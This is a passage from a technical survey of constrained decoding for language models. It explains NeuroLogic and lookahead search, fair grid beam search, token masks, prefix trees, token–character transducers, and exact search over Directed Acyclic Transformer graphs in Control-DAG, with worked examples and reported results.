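During the search, each clause is in one of four states. "Beef or steak" starts out unsatisfied but can still be satisfied, and it becomes permanently satisfied once either word appears. "No pork" starts out satisfied but can still be violated, and it becomes permanently violated if "pork" appears. The search discards any candidate with a permanently violated clause. It also discards candidates that are not among the most probable or that satisfy too few clauses compared with the others.

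The survivors form groups according to which clauses they have satisfied for good. These are the same combinations that state-based search tracks, but only those that actually occur among the survivors, and all of them share one beam of size *k*. Within a group, the search ranks each candidate by

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \max_{a} \frac{|\hat{a}|}{|a|},$$

where *a* is a required phrase that is still missing and *â* is the part of it that the text has just produced. If "apple tree" is required and the text so far is "The boy climbs an apple", half of the phrase is in place and the candidate receives a bonus of λ/2. The search then takes the best candidate of each group in turn until the beam is full.

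NeuroLogic treats required words as soft constraints. Dynamic allocation always considers the missing words as candidates, however improbable they are, whereas NeuroLogic can prune them for low probability at every step. It returns the best text among those that satisfy the most clauses, so some clauses may remain unsatisfied. On a large set of recipes, NeuroLogic raised the share of the given ingredients that the text mentioned from 86.5% to 95.8%, and reduced ingredients that were not on the list from 14.3 to 0.6 for every hundred given. With dynamic allocation, the figures were 89.6% and 1.15.

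The logical form also suits translation into languages with gendered nouns. If an English sentence shows that a doctor is a woman, the constraint can require the feminine German noun and forbid the masculine one. When Lu and colleagues used a separate program to work out gender from the pronouns, the system translated gender correctly for 91.0% of people, up from 60.5%. Supplying the true gender raised this to 95.0%.

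### Looking ahead

All these searches score a hypothesis by the tokens it already contains. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of what comes next, an idea from A\*, a classic method of finding shortest paths. In its example, a sentence must contain "car", "drive" and "snow", and the text so far is "I drive my car during the". The model gives "summer" a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2, so an ordinary search ranks "summer" higher. But "snow" is far more likely to follow "winter". Suppose the probability of "snow" a few words later is 0.01 after "summer" and 0.1 after "winter" (invented numbers). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.004 for "summer" and 0.02 for "winter", so "winter" ranks higher once the estimate is included.

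For each candidate, the decoder writes a provisional continuation of ℓ tokens. In the simplest version, it always picks the most probable next token. It checks how probable each missing phrase would be at every position in the continuation and keeps the highest value. It then adds the logarithm of that value, multiplied by a weight, to the candidate's score. An exact estimate would need every possible continuation, and finding the best one is computationally intractable. Results improved as ℓ increased to about five to seven tokens and then got worse, probably because guesses about more distant text are poor.

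Lu and colleagues compared the methods on CommonGen, using GPT-2 trained further on the benchmark's examples. Judges rated 100 sentences per method on a three-point scale.

| Search | Concepts present (%) | BLEU | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained beam search | 82.2 | 24.7 | not rated |
| Grid beam search | 97.4 | 18.4 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5 | 18.7 | 2.15 |
| State-based search | 97.6 | 20.6 | 2.23 |
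| NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 26.7 | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 97.6 | 28.2 | 2.60 |

The older methods included the required words but produced worse sentences than unconstrained beam search. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while the lookahead version produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth". The comparison is imperfect because Lu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and because grid search and dynamic allocation were not designed for alternative word forms, which may have lowered the quality of their output. The first three constrained methods should also never return a text without its required words, so their scores below 100% must come from the set-up or from the way the program recognised the words.

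Lookahead helped more when the task was harder. For a version of GPT-2 not trained on the benchmark, it raised the rating from 2.50 to 2.70, higher than any result for the trained model. In another test, a model not trained on the task had to write a question that contained given keywords and began with a question word followed by a verb. NeuroLogic included 90.6% of the keywords without lookahead and all of them with it.

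Later work replaced the provisional continuation with a probability estimate. *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) appends a description of the constraint to the partial text, such as "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill", and measures the probability the model assigns to that description. With Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, this raised the share of concepts present from 89.4% to 97.6%. The estimate is rough. Tu and colleagues tested various models on pairs of partial sentences that differed only in the last word, one of which came from a sentence with all the concepts. Many models picked the right one only a little more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

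NeuroLogic with lookahead also revived the idea of choosing required words automatically. In *Self-Ensemble of N-best Generation Hypotheses by Lexically Constrained Decoding*, Miyano, Kajiwara and Arase (2023) had a model write several versions of a text and trained a second model to predict which of their tokens belong in a good answer. The final search requires those tokens and can also forbid the rest. In a task of rephrasing direct replies in a conversation as indirect ones, required words alone raised BLEU from 26.9 to 30.9. Forbidding words as well did slightly worse, probably because between 20% and 28% of the tokens in the reference texts were on the forbidden list.

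### Why grid search places common words first

Lu and colleagues had remarked in 2020 that grid search tends to satisfy requirements greedily. In September 2026 Papay and Klinger explained why, measured the effect and proposed a correction. Suppose a text must contain "water" and "kettle", and an invented model gives these probabilities:

| Order | First word | Second word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
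| water, kettle | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| kettle, water | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

After one step, "water" and "kettle" have each covered one required token, so they compete in the same beam. If the beam has room for only one, the search keeps "water" and loses the better text. State-based search would keep both, because they have used different words. More generally, using a rare word lowers a hypothesis's probability, and the grid compares a hypothesis that has already used one with a rival that hasn't, without accounting for the drop the rival still faces. Rare words therefore tend to come late, whether or not they belong there.

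Papay and Klinger's fair grid beam search leaves the grid as it is and changes only the ranking within each beam. Instead of the probability of a hypothesis *h*, it compares

$$\ln P(h) - \mathcal{C}(h),$$

where the cost-to-go $\mathcal{C}(h)$ estimates how hard it will be to add the words still missing. To compute it, they give each transition of the automaton a length of −ln *P*(*w*), where *P*(*w*) is the average probability of the token *w* in texts of this kind. The cost is the length of the shortest path to an accepting state. If the requirements are separate single tokens, this is just the sum of −ln *P*(*w*) over the missing ones.

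In the example, suppose the average probability is 0.02 for "water" and 0.001 for "kettle". The hypothesis "water" still lacks "kettle", so its score is ln 0.05 + ln 0.001 = −9.90. The hypothesis "kettle" still lacks "water" and scores ln 0.01 + ln 0.02 = −8.52, so the search now keeps it and finds the better text. With single-token requirements, the correction has the same effect as dividing each hypothesis's probability by the average probabilities of the required words it has already used, so a hypothesis is no longer penalized merely because a required word is rare.

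The averages depend on the prompt and the constraints, so they can't be estimated from general word counts. Papay and Klinger instead average the next-token probabilities that the model produces during the search. They generate the first text with ordinary grid search and use the accumulated averages for each later one. Unlike the lookahead of Lu and colleagues, the correction needs no extra calls to the model, but it ignores context and can overestimate the remaining cost. An overestimate can remove A\* search's guarantee of finding the best path, but beam search doesn't have that guarantee anyway.

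The shortest-path calculation visits every state of the automaton, so the computation it needs still doubles with each added requirement. It runs once, before decoding, on an ordinary processor. The computation is negligible for ten single-token words, but thirty would mean about a billion states.

Papay and Klinger tested the correction in their experiment with one-sentence stories that had to contain five random words. They used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and a prompt that did not mention the words. For each of the 1,000 stories, they numbered the required words from 1 to 5 in order of appearance and calculated the rank correlation between a word's frequency and its number. A negative value means common words tend to come first.

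| Search | Rank correlation | Average negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| State-based | 0.018 (not significant) | 58.40 |
| Grid | −0.100 | 60.81 |
| Fair grid | 0.027 (not significant) | 60.48 |

The bias of grid search is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 10⁻¹¹), and the correction removes it. But the geometric mean probability of stories from fair grid search was only about 1.4 times that of stories from grid search, which closes about a seventh of the gap to state-based search on a logarithmic scale. State-based search also had 32 beams, while the other two had six each.

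Random words rarely belong together, so Papay and Klinger repeated the test on 400 sets of related concepts from CommonGen, using a larger model, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The correlation was −0.28 for grid search and −0.06 for fair grid search, both significantly different from zero. The average log-probability improved by more than 1, which makes the texts at least 2.7 times as probable. Without a state-based run for comparison, we can't tell whether the remaining −0.06 is bias or the order in which English sentences tend to mention these concepts.

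Readers did not judge whether the more probable texts were better in either experiment, and reference aversion is a reason not to assume they were. Both experiments also left the required words out of the prompt, which few users would do. When Papay and Klinger included the required words in the prompt in preliminary runs, the average probabilities of those words changed considerably, and fair grid search with averages computed in advance gave erratic results.

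## Keeping the output inside a permitted vocabulary

Enforcing a permitted vocabulary does not require the separate beams or banks used for required words, because the decoder only has to block disallowed tokens at each step. The hard part is determining which tokens to block, because the vocabulary is specified in words but the model generates tokens.

### Allowed tokens and allowed words

Every language model has a token inventory, the full set of tokens it can read and write. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, put its size at 128,000 for Llama 3, 151,000 for the Qwen models and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Researchers usually call the inventory the model's "vocabulary", which is easy to confuse with a permitted vocabulary, a list of words. A list of allowed tokens is a subset of the inventory. A program can enforce it directly,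 but the result is not the same as enforcing a list of words.

Suppose the allowed words are "teacher", "going" and "plays", and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits them into "teach" + "er", "go" + "ing" and "play" + "s". A decoder that allows only these six tokens can write the three words, but it can also write "playing", a real word that isn't on the list, and "teachs", which isn't a word.

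Blocking single tokens has the opposite problem, because it also removes permitted words. If the tokenizer splits "carpet" into "car" + "pet", a user might block "car" to keep "carpet" out, but that also removes the word "car" and "cargo" ("car" + "go"). Blocking "pet" instead removes the word "pet" and "trumpet" ("trum" + "pet").

### Token masks and banned phrases

To apply a token mask, the program sets the model's raw score for every blocked token to minus infinity. The probabilities of the remaining tokens then increase proportionally so that they add up to one. If a mask allows only "the" (0.33) and "your" (0.15) after "So long and thanks for", their probabilities rise to 0.33/0.48 = 0.69 and 0.15/0.48 = 0.31.

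A mask can stay the same throughout the text or change at every step. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for version 4.38 of a widely used software library, describes settings for both. One setting blocks a list of tokens everywhere in the text. Another blocks a list of token sequences, so it can exclude words or phrases of more than one token. The most general setting uses a function supplied by the user, which takes the text so far and returns the allowed next tokens.

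To ban a sequence of tokens, the decoder must change its mask as the text grows. It blocks the last token of the sequence only when the text already ends in the tokens before it. If "car" + "pet" is banned, the decoder blocks "pet" only directly after "car", so "cargo" and "trumpet" remain available. This is the forbidden-phrase automaton from the first section, applied to tokens.

However, such a ban covers one token sequence, and a word can have several. If the inventory also contains "carp" and "et", the model can still write "carpet" with those. If it contains the single letters too, eight sequences spell the word. In the worst case, a word of *n* letters can be split into tokens in 2^(*n*−1) ways, or 32 for "carpet".

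### Spaces, capitals and word forms

Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the second word. In Llama 3.1, according to *Lost in Space* (2025), "culture" with a leading space is token 7829 and "culture" without one is token 70905. The duplication keeps token sequences short, because a text of *n* one-token words would need *n* − 1 extra tokens if each space were a separate token.

Banning only one version of "pet", with or without a leading space, leaves the other available. In the middle of a sentence, a user can therefore ban the word "pet" but keep "carpet" and "trumpet" by blocking only the version with the space. This ban fails at the start of a text or after an opening bracket, where the word "pet" has no leading space.

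Capitalization adds more versions, because "Culture" and "CULTURE" have different token sequences. Whoever compiles a list containing "go" also has to decide whether it permits "goes", "going" and "went", since the tokenizer can't determine this. Rules for adding endings would produce "goed" and miss "went", so looking up the forms in a dictionary and listing each one separately is safer. All these variants are easier to specify in letters and spaces than in tokens.

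### Prefix trees for closed lists

Some applications permit only a fixed set of complete answers, such as the names of the tools a program may call. A prefix tree stores such a list by merging the beginnings that entries share. In the example of Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, the entries are "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The tree has one path for "medical_" and then three branches. With a small token inventory, the masks are as follows:

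| Text so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | medical |
| medical | _bill, _cod, _rec |
| medical_bill | ing |
| medical_cod | ing |
| medical_rec | ords |
| any complete entry | end marker |

A fixed list of the same six tokens would have allowed "medical_recing". If one entry begins another, as "get" begins "get_user", the mask after "get" allows the end marker and the tokens that continue the longer name. The mask blocks any token that runs past the end of an entry.

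When entries share beginnings, the tree can be much smaller than the list. The 74,719 diagnosis codes in the American ICD-10-CM system contain 555,723 characters, but their tree has only 104,709 nodes. The masks also allow few tokens. For a list of tool names and a model with a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, Xu and Bouyarmane found 72 allowed tokens at the root and an average of six after the first character.

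Each node of this tree stands for a character, so one token may cross several nodes. To find which tokens fit at each node, Xu and Bouyarmane run the Aho–Corasick algorithm over the tree with every token as a search pattern, which keeps preparation fast even for long lists. GENRE, a 2021 system that links names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, avoids this step by storing each name as a sequence of tokens. The mask at a node is then the list of its branches, but the tree allows only one token sequence per name.

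A prefix tree guarantees that the answer is on the list, but not that it is correct. Xu and Bouyarmane used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Without the tree, only 6.6% of its answers were on the list and 4.8% were correct. With the tree, every answer was on the list and 24.8% were correct. On a set of 150 categories, however, the tree lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B from 72.4% to 63.0% with the same prompt. When that model reasoned in writing before it chose from the tree, its accuracy was 73.8%.

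### Spelling tokens out as characters

For running text, the prefix tree needs a loop. After a complete word, a space or punctuation mark leads back to the root, where the next word begins. If *W* stands for any allowed word and *S* for any separator, the pattern is

$$W\,(S\,W)^*,$$

with an optional full stop at the end. Control-DAG, a system covered in the next section, uses a dictionary automaton of this sort. The automaton reads characters, while the model produces tokens.

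Koo and colleagues connect the two with a transducer, an automaton that reads one sequence while writing another. Theirs reads tokens and writes the characters that spell them. Its root state is both the start state and the only accepting state, and each token has a loop that leaves the root and returns to it. Each step of a loop writes one character, and the last step also reads the token. Loops that begin with the same characters can share their first steps.

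The next operation, composition, feeds the transducer's output into the character automaton, producing a single automaton that reads tokens. You can also build it by hand by following each token's characters from each state of the character automaton. If the automaton can read all of the characters, you add a transition for the whole token from that state to the state reached.

Koo and colleagues illustrate this with the five tokens "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food", and the pattern (foo)+d, meaning one or more repetitions of "foo" followed by "d". The character automaton has five states: the start, then one each for having just read "f", "fo" and "foo", and an accepting state after "d". From the "foo" state, another "f" begins a new repetition. Now spell out the tokens from the start. "For" gets as far as "fo" and then fails, since the automaton has no transition for "r" there. "Oo" fails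 at its first letter. The other three succeed. Repeating this for every state gives the token automaton:

| State | f | oo | foo | for | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | to "f" | blocked | to "foo" | blocked | to the end |
| After "f" | blocked | to "foo" | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| After "foo" | to "f" | blocked | to "foo" | blocked | to the end |
| End (accepting) | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

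Each row is a token mask. The "fo" state has disappeared because no token ends there. The token "food" covers the last repetition of "foo" and the final "d" in one step, although these belong to different parts of the pattern. The text "foofood" can be tokenized in two ways, as "foo" + "food" or as "f" + "oo" + "food", and the automaton accepts both.

The same procedure solves the problem of the three allowed words. After "teach", the mask includes "er" but not "s", because no allowed word begins with "teachs". After "teacher", it includes "go" with a leading space, because the space separates the words and "go" begins "going". It does not include "go" without the space.

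The correctness proof first shows that any route through the transducer consists of complete loops, so the characters it writes are exactly the spellings of the tokens, in order. Composition then passes those characters to an automaton that accepts exactly the strings matching the pattern, so the token automaton accepts a token sequence if and only if the text it spells matches. This means that every accepted output fits the pattern and that an allowed text can be written in any way the available tokens permit. The theorem applies only to finished sequences, so it doesn't cover output cut off by a length limit.

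Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, build essentially the same machine in the opposite direction, from characters to tokens. They prove that if the character automaton is deterministic and as small as possible, the token automaton is also deterministic. This avoids a second conversion from nondeterministic to deterministic form, which can take exponential time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) combines a transducer from tokens to characters with another that groups the characters into a grammar's basic units.

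Forbidding words is difficult in practice because almost every token is still allowed at almost every point, so a single state may have more than 100,000 transitions. Koo and colleagues replace these with one transition that refers to a mask prepared in advance, such as one for all tokens without a line break. When a token matches both an ordinary transition and a mask, their program follows the ordinary transition as a heuristic.

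### Strings that the tokens cannot spell

After composition, the token automaton accepts an allowed string only if the available tokens can spell it. Koo and colleagues give the example of a pattern for hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, and a token inventory that contains only the digits. The token automaton still accepts "255" but not "FF". The decoder does not report the loss, and every output still matches the pattern.

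Missing tokens can also lead the decoder into a dead end. Keep the five tokens above and allow just two strings, "food" and "form". Li and colleagues define the valid next tokens after a text *x* as

$$c(x) = \{v \in V : \text{some string } y \text{ makes } xvy \text{ an allowed text}\},$$

where *V* is the token inventory. By this definition four tokens are valid at the start: "f", "foo", "for" and "food". But "for" needs an "m" to become "form", and no token supplies one. "Foo" needs a "d", which no token supplies by itself, and "f" can only lead to "foo". Only "food" can be finished. Li and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that tokens can spell every string.

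Without that assumption, the decoder needs a backward search. The search marks the accepting states of the token automaton, then repeatedly marks every state from which some token leads to a marked state, until nothing changes. A mask that allows only transitions to marked states never leaves the decoder without a next step. In *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation*, Nidhögg (2026) proved the corresponding result for automata that read characters together with token-boundary markers. The result requires the start state to be marked, and it doesn't guarantee that the text ever ends, since a loop can continue forever.

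Cognetta and Okazaki include every individual character in the token inventory, so that tokens can spell any string. Many current tokenizers achieve the same by including all 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. A permitted word can still become impossible to spell when a user combines a word list with a list of blocked tokens. For example, blocking single-letter tokens may remove the only way to write an unusual name.

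### Which tokenization to allow

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenization. In Cognetta and Okazaki's example, the tokens are "a", "b", "ab" and "aba", and the text is "abaab". A tokenizer that always takes the longest matching token produces "aba" + "ab". A constraint on characters alone accepts this and five other sequences, such as "ab" + "a" + "a" + "b". A language model treats these as different inputs, so an unusual sequence can lower the quality of the text that follows.

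Cognetta and Okazaki therefore add a transducer that admits only canonical tokenizations. This is fairly simple for a longest-match tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding, a very common method, looked harder because it merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority rather than from left to right, but they show that finite automata can handle it too.

Writing out the automaton may still be impractical. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes one with a state for each token and a transition wherever one token may canonically follow another. For GPT-2, this automaton has 50,000 states and nearly 2.5 billion transitions, because most pairs are allowed. Storing only the disallowed pairs takes far less memory.

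In practice the restriction may change little. Xu and Bouyarmane ran their character tree and a tree of canonical token sequences on the same tool-selection task, with 100 test cases for each of four list sizes between 500 and 5,000. The two trees produced identical tokens every time. But they used greedy decoding, and sampling would occasionally pick an improbable tokenization.

Forcing the wrong tokenization can do more damage than allowing too many. Koo and colleagues imagine a model choosing between two commands, foo(123) and bar(456):

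| Tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| fo, o(1, 2, 3) | 0.4 |
| bar, (, 456, ) | 0.3 |
| foo, (, 123, ) | 0.2 |
| ba, r(4, 5, 6) | 0.1 |

The model assigns foo(123) a higher probability than bar(456), both in total (0.6 against 0.4) and when comparing the best single tokenization of each. A simple constraint program might forbid tokens that mix letters with brackets. This removes the first and last rows and makes bar(456) the more probable output. A permitted-vocabulary constraint that forbids tokens from crossing word boundaries could cause the same reversal.

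### Vocabularies taken from the input

Some tasks need a new permitted vocabulary for each input. For example, a program that extracts names from a document should return only names that occur in it. Koo and colleagues provide a constraint that limits the output to an unbroken piece of a given text, such as a user's request. A regular expression that lists all such pieces grows with the square of the text's length, but the automaton for this constraint grows only linearly.

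A simpler constraint allows any token that occurs in the input, in any order. *Multilingual Generative Language Models for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Event Argument Extraction* (2022) tested this on finding the participants in an event. For mT5-base, it raised the average score from 39.7 to 39.9 when the test language differed from the training language, but lowered it from 67.8 to 67.0 when the two were the same. According to the paper, the score fell because blocking a token often changes the rest of the output too, even where the original continuation was correct. The model can also still join tokens from different words. *Lexicon-constrained Copying Network for Chinese Abstractive Summarization* (2020) instead adds the source text's characters and words to the possible outputs, but this requires a model built for copying.

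*Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (García Ferrero, 2024) requires models to copy whole words from the input in their original order. The models label names by repeating the input sentence with tags around each person, place or organization. An automaton allows the model only to copy the next word, open a tag if none is open, or close an open tag that contains at least one word. If a word consists of several tokens, the model must copy them all before it does anything else. The output ends when the model has copied every word and closed every tag. The model decides only where the tags go and which type they are.

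He trained the models on labelled English sentences and tested them on other languages. The F1 scores for mT0-XL, which has 3.7 billion parameters, were:

| Test language | Unconstrained | Copying constraint |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| chiShona | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| isiXhosa | 27.0 | 55.8 |
| isiZulu | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| Average of 19 African languages | 59.8 | 65.7 |

The three languages listed by name account for about three quarters of the total gain. They attach prefixes to names, as in the isiZulu "waseThekwini", and the unconstrained model tended to follow the English pattern and split such words, in this case into "wase" and "Thekwini". It also altered words, turning "Kaliforni" into "California" in a Mossi sentence and replacing an isiZulu name with a similar word from Chichewa. Larger versions of the model invented fewer words but split just as many.

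Part of the improvement comes from the scoring method, which matches labels to words by position. A split word misaligns the labels, so the sentence counts as wrong even if the model found the name, but a translated name does not lower the score.

The constraint can lower scores, although García Ferrero argues that it can never make the output worse because it removes only invalid sequences from the search. In his own results with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the score fell from 73.1 to 71.4 for Kiswahili and from 62.0 to 61.3 for Hausa. An invalid output can still have most of its labels right, and the valid output that replaces it may have fewer right.

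## Intersecting constraints with a graph of all candidate outputs

Token masks keep a text inside a permitted vocabulary, and separate beams or banks get required words into it, but neither method guarantees finding the most probable text that meets the constraints. An exact search needs a different kind of model, one that produces a graph of all its candidate outputs before the decoder chooses among them. *Control-DAG* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to enforce required names and a permitted vocabulary together.

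### Why most language models rule out an exact search

The models in the previous sections are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and each token's probability depends on every token before it. Suppose a text must contain "noon", and a search has reached "noon booking" (probability 0.24) and "your booking for noon" (0.084). Both meet the requirement, so the constraint automaton is in the same state after each. But if the model gives "confirmed" a probability of 0.2 after the first and 0.9 after the second, the second text becomes more probable, at 0.076 against 0.048. An exact search therefore can't safely discard either one, and the number of partial texts it may have to keep grows exponentially with length.

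*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every simple recurrent network, whether the network gives any text a probability above a given threshold. These networks were a common kind of language model at the time. The problem is still NP-complete if the network's probabilities sum to one and the text has a polynomial length limit. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) extends the first result to constraints. No algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton accepts any text above the threshold, because the automaton may be one that accepts every text.

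A weighted automaton is much easier to search. It is a finite automaton with a number on each transition, here a probability, and the probability of a path is the product of the numbers along it. The possible continuations and their probabilities depend only on the current state, so when two partial texts reach the same state, the search can permanently discard the less probable one.

Intersecting a weighted automaton with a constraint automaton gives another weighted automaton, which contains only the texts that satisfy the constraint, with their original probabilities. If the length of each transition is the negative logarithm of its probability, the most probable path is the shortest, and standard algorithms can find it.

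### A model that produces a graph

The Directed Acyclic Transformer produces a graph of this kind (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022, *Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*). Non-autoregressive models are fast because they predict all tokens at once, but earlier ones predicted each position independently and could mix words from different translations. If "thank you" and "many thanks" were both good translations, such a model might write "many you".

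The Directed Acyclic Transformer can keep the two translations apart by placing them on different paths through a graph. It creates several times as many vertices as the source sentence has tokens. Each vertex has a probability for every token in the vocabulary and a transition probability to every later vertex. To write a text, the decoder follows a path from the first vertex to the last and takes one token from each vertex on the way. For a path $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and tokens $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the joint probability is

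$$P(y, a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(y_i \mid a_i, x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{M-1} P(a_{i+1} \mid a_i, x).$$

The graph resembles the word lattices of older statistical translation systems, except that the model predicts the whole graph at once instead of building it with a search algorithm. Researchers still use the design, for example in *Multilingual Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation without Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

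### A small graph worked by hand

The following invented graph produces short confirmation messages:

| Vertex | Tokens | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | your 0.7, noon 0.3 | 2 (1.0) |
| 2 | booking 1.0 | 3 (0.2), 5 (0.8) |
| 3 | for 1.0 | 4 (1.0) |
| 4 | noon 0.6, two 0.4 | 5 (1.0) |
| 5 | confirmed 1.0 | none |

It contains six texts, and the most probable is "your booking confirmed", at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Now suppose the text must contain "noon". The constraint automaton has two states, "noon not yet used" and "noon used", so each state of the intersection pairs one of these with a position in the graph. The search works through the graph from left to right and keeps the most probable partial text for each pair:

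| Next vertex | "Noon" not yet used | "Noon" used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | your, 0.70 | noon, 0.30 |
| 3 | your booking, 0.14 | noon booking, 0.06 |
| 4 | your booking for, 0.14 | noon booking for, 0.06 |
| 5 | your booking, 0.56 | noon booking, 0.24 |
| finished | your booking confirmed, 0.56 | noon booking confirmed, 0.24 |

Four partial texts reach vertex 5 with "noon" used: "noon booking" (0.24), "your booking for noon" (0.084), "noon booking for noon" (0.036) and "noon booking for two" (0.024). The search keeps only the most probable. This is safe because any continuation from vertex 5 multiplies all four probabilities by the same number. Only the right-hand column ends in an accepting state, so the answer is "noon booking confirmed", with probability 0.24.

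The procedure resembles state-based beam search with one hypothesis per beam, except that it has a beam for each pair of graph vertex and constraint state. One hypothesis is enough because the model's scores from a vertex onward don't depend on the path taken to it. The search is exact, but each required word can still double the size of the intersection, which can have up to 2^*m* copies of the graph for *m* required words.

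The lack of memory also makes the model weaker. Vertex 4 gives "noon" the same probability whether or not the word has already appeared, which is how "noon booking for noon confirmed" gets into the graph. When the tokens are pieces of words, the same weakness produces non-words. In one of Control-DAG's examples, an unconstrained search produced "Performhanna" in a message about a song by the performer Rihanna.

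### The best path and the best text

Even an exact shortest-path search may miss the most probable text, because a text's probability can be split across several paths. If "table booked" lies on two paths with probability 0.2 each and "booking confirmed" lies on one path with probability 0.3, the search returns "booking confirmed", although "table booked" has a total probability of 0.4. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues list finding the best path as easy and finding the best text as NP-complete for nondeterministic weighted automata in general. In a deterministic automaton, each text has only one path, so the two problems are the same.

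*Viterbi Decoding of Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Shao, Ma and Feng, 2022) compares its Joint-Viterbi method with lookahead decoding. Joint-Viterbi finds the best combination of path and text for every possible length, while lookahead chooses the best next vertex and token one step at a time. On English–German translation, Joint-Viterbi found the text with the higher total probability in 41.6% of cases and lookahead in 24.4%; the rest were ties. A better path therefore usually means a more probable text, but not always. Joint-Viterbi improved translation quality by an average of 0.33 BLEU over four translation directions.

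Like beam search, Joint-Viterbi is biased toward short outputs. To correct this, Shao and colleagues divide the log-probability of the best text of each length *i* by $i^{\beta}$ and choose the length with the highest result. Changing β makes the output longer or shorter with almost no extra computation, because the search has already found the best text of each length.

### From graph to constrained text

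Control-DAG applies this kind of search to two tasks. In Schema-Guided Dialogue, a set of conversations with virtual assistants, the input is a list of actions, such as confirming a restaurant and a time, and the output is a sentence for the user. In DART, the input is a set of subject-relation-object facts. The model, DA-T5, is a Directed Acyclic Transformer with the architecture of T5-small, a text-to-text model from Google. It starts from random weights and is trained on each dataset separately. Its graph has five vertices per input token.

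The program first prunes the graph by keeping only the most probable tokens and transitions at each vertex, three of each for the dialogue set and five of each for DART. Chen, Lin and colleagues justify this by noting that, in the trained model's graphs, an average of only 1.58 tokens and 1.68 transitions per vertex have a probability above 0.2.

Pruning can remove required names, so the program puts some of their tokens back. If a vertex keeps one token of a name, the program also keeps the name's next token at each vertex that directly follows it. For example, if a vertex keeps "Hong", its direct successors keep "Kong", however improbable it is. The program doesn't restore a name's first token, so if "Hong" is not among the top three tokens at any vertex, no path contains "Hong Kong" and the intersection is empty. The reported slot error rate of zero suggests that this did not happen in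 the tests, but the algorithm doesn't prevent it.

Next the program turns the graph into a weighted automaton by moving the tokens from the vertices to the transitions. A kept token *t* at vertex *u*, combined with a kept transition from *u* to *v*, becomes one transition of length

$$-\log P(t \mid u) - \log P(v \mid u).$$

It then builds one required-phrase automaton for each name and intersects the graph with all of them. Each automaton reads the whole text independently, so one stretch of text can satisfy two requirements. *Mitra* (Hauhio and Friberg, 2024) gives the example of a Finnish sentence whose translation needs both "forest fire regime" and "forest fire". Separate automata would accept a text containing only "forest fire regime". The automaton in *Mitra* assigns each stretch of text to a single term and tracks all possible assignments at once.

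The vocabulary automaton combines three smaller ones:

$$(A_{\text{dictionary}} \cup A_{\text{special}} \cup A_{\text{names}})^*.$$

The first automaton accepts dictionary words, but only when they are split into tokens the way the tokenizer splits them. The second accepts numbers, punctuation and special tokens. The third accepts only whole names from the input, so it may accept "Hong Kong" but not "Hong". The program builds the first two in advance and the third afresh for each input, then intersects the combined automaton with the graph.

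### Controlling the length

The last step chooses the length of the text. A linear formula predicts a target from the length *x* of the input, which for DART is 0.5*x* + 11.9 tokens, rounded up. (For the dialogue set the paper prints 26.1*x* + 0.4. The two numbers must be the wrong way round, because a graph with five vertices per input token can't hold a text that long.) The program looks for the best text of each length up to slightly above the target. If a text of length *l* is shorter than the target *L*, the program multiplies its cost, the negative log-probability, by

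$$\exp\left(\frac{L}{l} - 1\right).$$

For a target of 20 tokens, a 16-token text with a cost of 8 has an adjusted cost of 8 × 1.28 = 10.3, so it would lose to a 20-token text with a cost of 10.

After the intersections, the automaton can have more than 30,000 states, and Chen, Lin and colleagues found the exact search over all lengths impractical. They instead search only the most probable transitions from each state, keeping just enough for their combined probability to exceed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, this leaves about one transition per state, so the search is close to greedy.

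| Step | Exact or approximate |
|---|---|
| Pruning the graph | Approximate; can remove the best acceptable text, or all of them |
| Converting it to a weighted automaton | Exact for what pruning has left |
| Intersecting it with the constraints | Exact |
| Finding the shortest path, without length control | Exact for the path, but not always for the text |
| Searching with length control | Approximate |

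Pruning can change the answer even in the small example above. If each vertex kept only its most probable token, vertex 1 would lose "noon". The best text containing "noon" would then be "your booking for noon confirmed", with a probability of 0.084 instead of 0.24.

The approximate length search is less dangerous. It may miss the most probable text, but any text it returns still satisfies all the constraints, because every complete path in the intersection does.

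### Errors and quality on the dialogue set

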